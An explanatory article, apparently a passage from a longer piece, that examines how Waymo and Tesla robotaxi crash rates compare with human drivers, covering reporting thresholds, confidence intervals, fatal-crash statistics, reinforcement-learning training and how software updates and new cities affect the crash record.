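|---|---|---|
| Any reported contact | 372 | 7.4 |
| Possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 |
| Possibly police-reportable, with an injury | 14 | 0.28 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |

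In a like-for-like comparison, Waymo crashes 68% less often than human drivers. Comparing the first rate with the human rate of 4.06 would wrongly suggest that Waymo crashes 83% more often, because the first rate counts every contact, while the human rate counts only police-reported crashes. Until June 2025, NHTSA's order covered any physical contact with a driverless car. One company, for example, reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

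In Waymo's current data, 41% of reported collisions not involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

In June 2025, NHTSA's amended order raised the crash-reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Reports per mile could therefore fall after that date even if the cars drove exactly as before, so comparing one company's older reports with another's newer ones would be misleading.

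### What "95% fewer" refers to

In June 2025, Waymo (2025) shifted the emphasis of its public safety page to the most severe crash outcomes, where differences in reporting matter less. Its headline claim from September 2026 is that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes with a "serious injury or worse" than human drivers.

A crash enters that count only if Waymo's initial report to NHTSA lists the worst injury as serious or fatal and the police report then gives someone involved the code A, for an incapacitating injury, or K, for killed. That person can be inside or outside the Waymo car, and the crash counts regardless of who was at fault. If Waymo has not obtained the police report by the time it publishes, it marks the case as unknown.

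Waymo gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes, which works out to three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The table gives counts calculated in the same way for all three main outcomes. Its confidence intervals use the exact Poisson method and treat the human rates as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
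| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first row has the largest reduction and the least data. If police reports later raised the crash count from three to five, the reduction would fall only to 91%.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates, matched to Waymo's cars by vehicle type, road type and location (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, 2025). They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and they raise the any-injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that increase, the reduction in any-injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such adjustment, so it may understate how often human drivers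 have these crashes.

Part of the reduction in injuries must also come from empty taxis, which have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were unoccupied. This probably doesn't explain most of the reduction, because the reduction in airbag deployments is almost the same, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

Insurance claims provide another check. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo staff helped write that study too, but liability claims come from different records and are a closer measure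 of fault.

### Too few miles to settle deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which is equivalent to 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording no fatal crashes over that distance, so Waymo's record is weak evidence that its rate is lower.

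At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It includes them in its serious-injury category, which implies there have been at most three. At least one has occurred. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

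The conclusion depends on one or two crashes. A fleet with the human rate would have at most one fatal crash about 2% of the time, at most two about 6% and at most three about 15%. RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which Waymo has almost reached, does not help because it applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. It reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles (92,000 km). Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 miles.

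Whether Tesla's cars did better or worse than human drivers depends on how a crash is defined. They crashed about five times as often as the average US driver is involved in a police-reported crash, but only about a quarter as often as San Francisco ride-hail cars whose instruments recorded every bump. Both comparisons point the same way across the whole confidence interval, so the definition matters more here than the small sample.

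If a safety monitor stopped the car just before it hit something, no crash entered the record. The 14 crashes therefore reflect how the software and the monitors performed together, and the software alone might have had more.

Tesla initially withheld the descriptions of its crashes but later released them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces all the cases from July 2025 to March 2026. Every car had a monitor aboard. In six cases, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In five, the car touched a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb or a parked tow truck while the automated system was driving. In two others, a remote operator took control and drove the car into a fence or a construction barricade.

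The number of reports had risen to 22 by July 2026 and to 36 after the September data release, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, a summary of Electrek's analysis. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* gives a total of 43 by November, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph.

Only four of the Cybercab's eight reported crashes happened in driverless operation. In the other four, a test driver was using Tesla's driver-assistance system, and NHTSA records such crashes in a separate database. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, ties all eight to the launch of the driverless service.

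Tesla has not released the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate from the 43 reports. The company counts 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). In December it announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. The first total would give one crash per 72,000 miles, and the second would give one per 233,000 miles. Neither rate is valid, because the 43 reports include crashes with monitors aboard and do not cover the same period as either total.

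Tesla also says that its driverless cars have injured nobody. Tesla Mag explains that this count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out a case where another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo's injury count has no such exclusion. A federal filing reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* also raises doubts about Tesla's count of zero. In September 2026 a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later reported seeking medical care.

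The absence of airbag deployments is better evidence. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment over the same 3.1 million miles. At that rate, the chance of having none would be about 2%. This suggests that Tesla's cars have fewer severe crashes, although the estimate is Tesla's own and the cars drive mostly at low speeds in limited areas.

Other companies have published less. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 possibly police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate without full mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. This can show that a fleet has an unusually large share of one kind of crash, but not whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers.

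### Where reinforcement learning enters

In 2022, Waymo's researchers argued for reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, combining imitation with simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In simulation, this policy had over 38% fewer failures on the hardest scenarios than one trained by imitation alone. The paper does not describe the software in Waymo's taxis.

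Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training a driving model in simulation, where reinforcement learning rewards or penalises its actions and a separate critic model helps to identify poor driving. Waymo then uses large models to train smaller ones that can run in the car. Reinforcement learning is one stage in this process, which also includes learning from recorded driving. Self-play likewise helped to train the policy in Xiaomi's small *DriveZero* fleet.

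A fleet's crash rate reflects the performance of the whole driving system, from sensors to brakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to CBS News, Waymo said the car had detected the child and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and NHTSA said the injuries were minor. The outcome depended on how early the sensors detected the child, how fast the car was going, how quickly the software reacted and how well the brakes worked. A better policy or a better camera could have improved some of these factors.

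A fleet's crash record also reflects human actions and decisions that are not part of the training method. Waymo's remote staff give its cars extra information in confusing situations. Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the car themselves, and UA.News lists five crashes that happened after they took over. Companies also choose the streets and weather in which their cars operate.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on crashes, a company would have to run two versions of its software that differed only in that training stage, on similar roads. If one version had Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and the other had half that rate, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 37 million miles with each version. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet could complete the test in just over four months,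 but half the passengers would have to ride with software the company expected to be worse.

### New software and new cities

The crash record covers many versions of the software. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, partly because splitting them into smaller groups would make the results less certain. Recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but a new release could perform differently.

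A fleet's crash record can overstate its current risk after a software update, because it still includes crashes caused by faults the update fixed. CBS News reports that in 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars to fix a software fault that had caused them to hit chains, gates and other barriers.

An update can also introduce a fault that barely changes the cumulative crash rate at first. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes, one week of driving would raise Waymo's cumulative rate by only about 1.5%. Analyzing recent miles separately would probably reveal the change within about a month. But serious-injury crashes have occurred about once per 90 million miles, or once every five months at 4 million miles a week, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

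Apparent improvements are just as hard to interpret. Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% after 170 million miles, 94% after 220 million and 95% after 271 million. At the current benchmark rate, a cumulative total of three crashes at all three dates would give those percentages. Waymo may therefore have driven the last 100 million miles without another serious-injury crash. Even if the software had not improved, there was about a 17% chance of a crash-free stretch that long.

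Roads, weather and other drivers differ between cities, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo expands later. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo has also driven too few freeway miles to include them in its comparison.

Insurers have a standard way to combine an established record with a short local one, called credibility weighting:

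estimated rate = Z × rate in the new city + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere

Z lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the new city supplies more data. The two crashes in Austin in 2024 would justify only a small Z. With Z = 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 × 3.60 + 0.9 × 1.26, or about 1.5 crashes per million miles. This assumes that driving elsewhere is a useful guide to driving in Austin, which proved roughly right. That assumption would be much weaker for a first winter in a snowy city, and the company would need local evidence before relying on the old rate.
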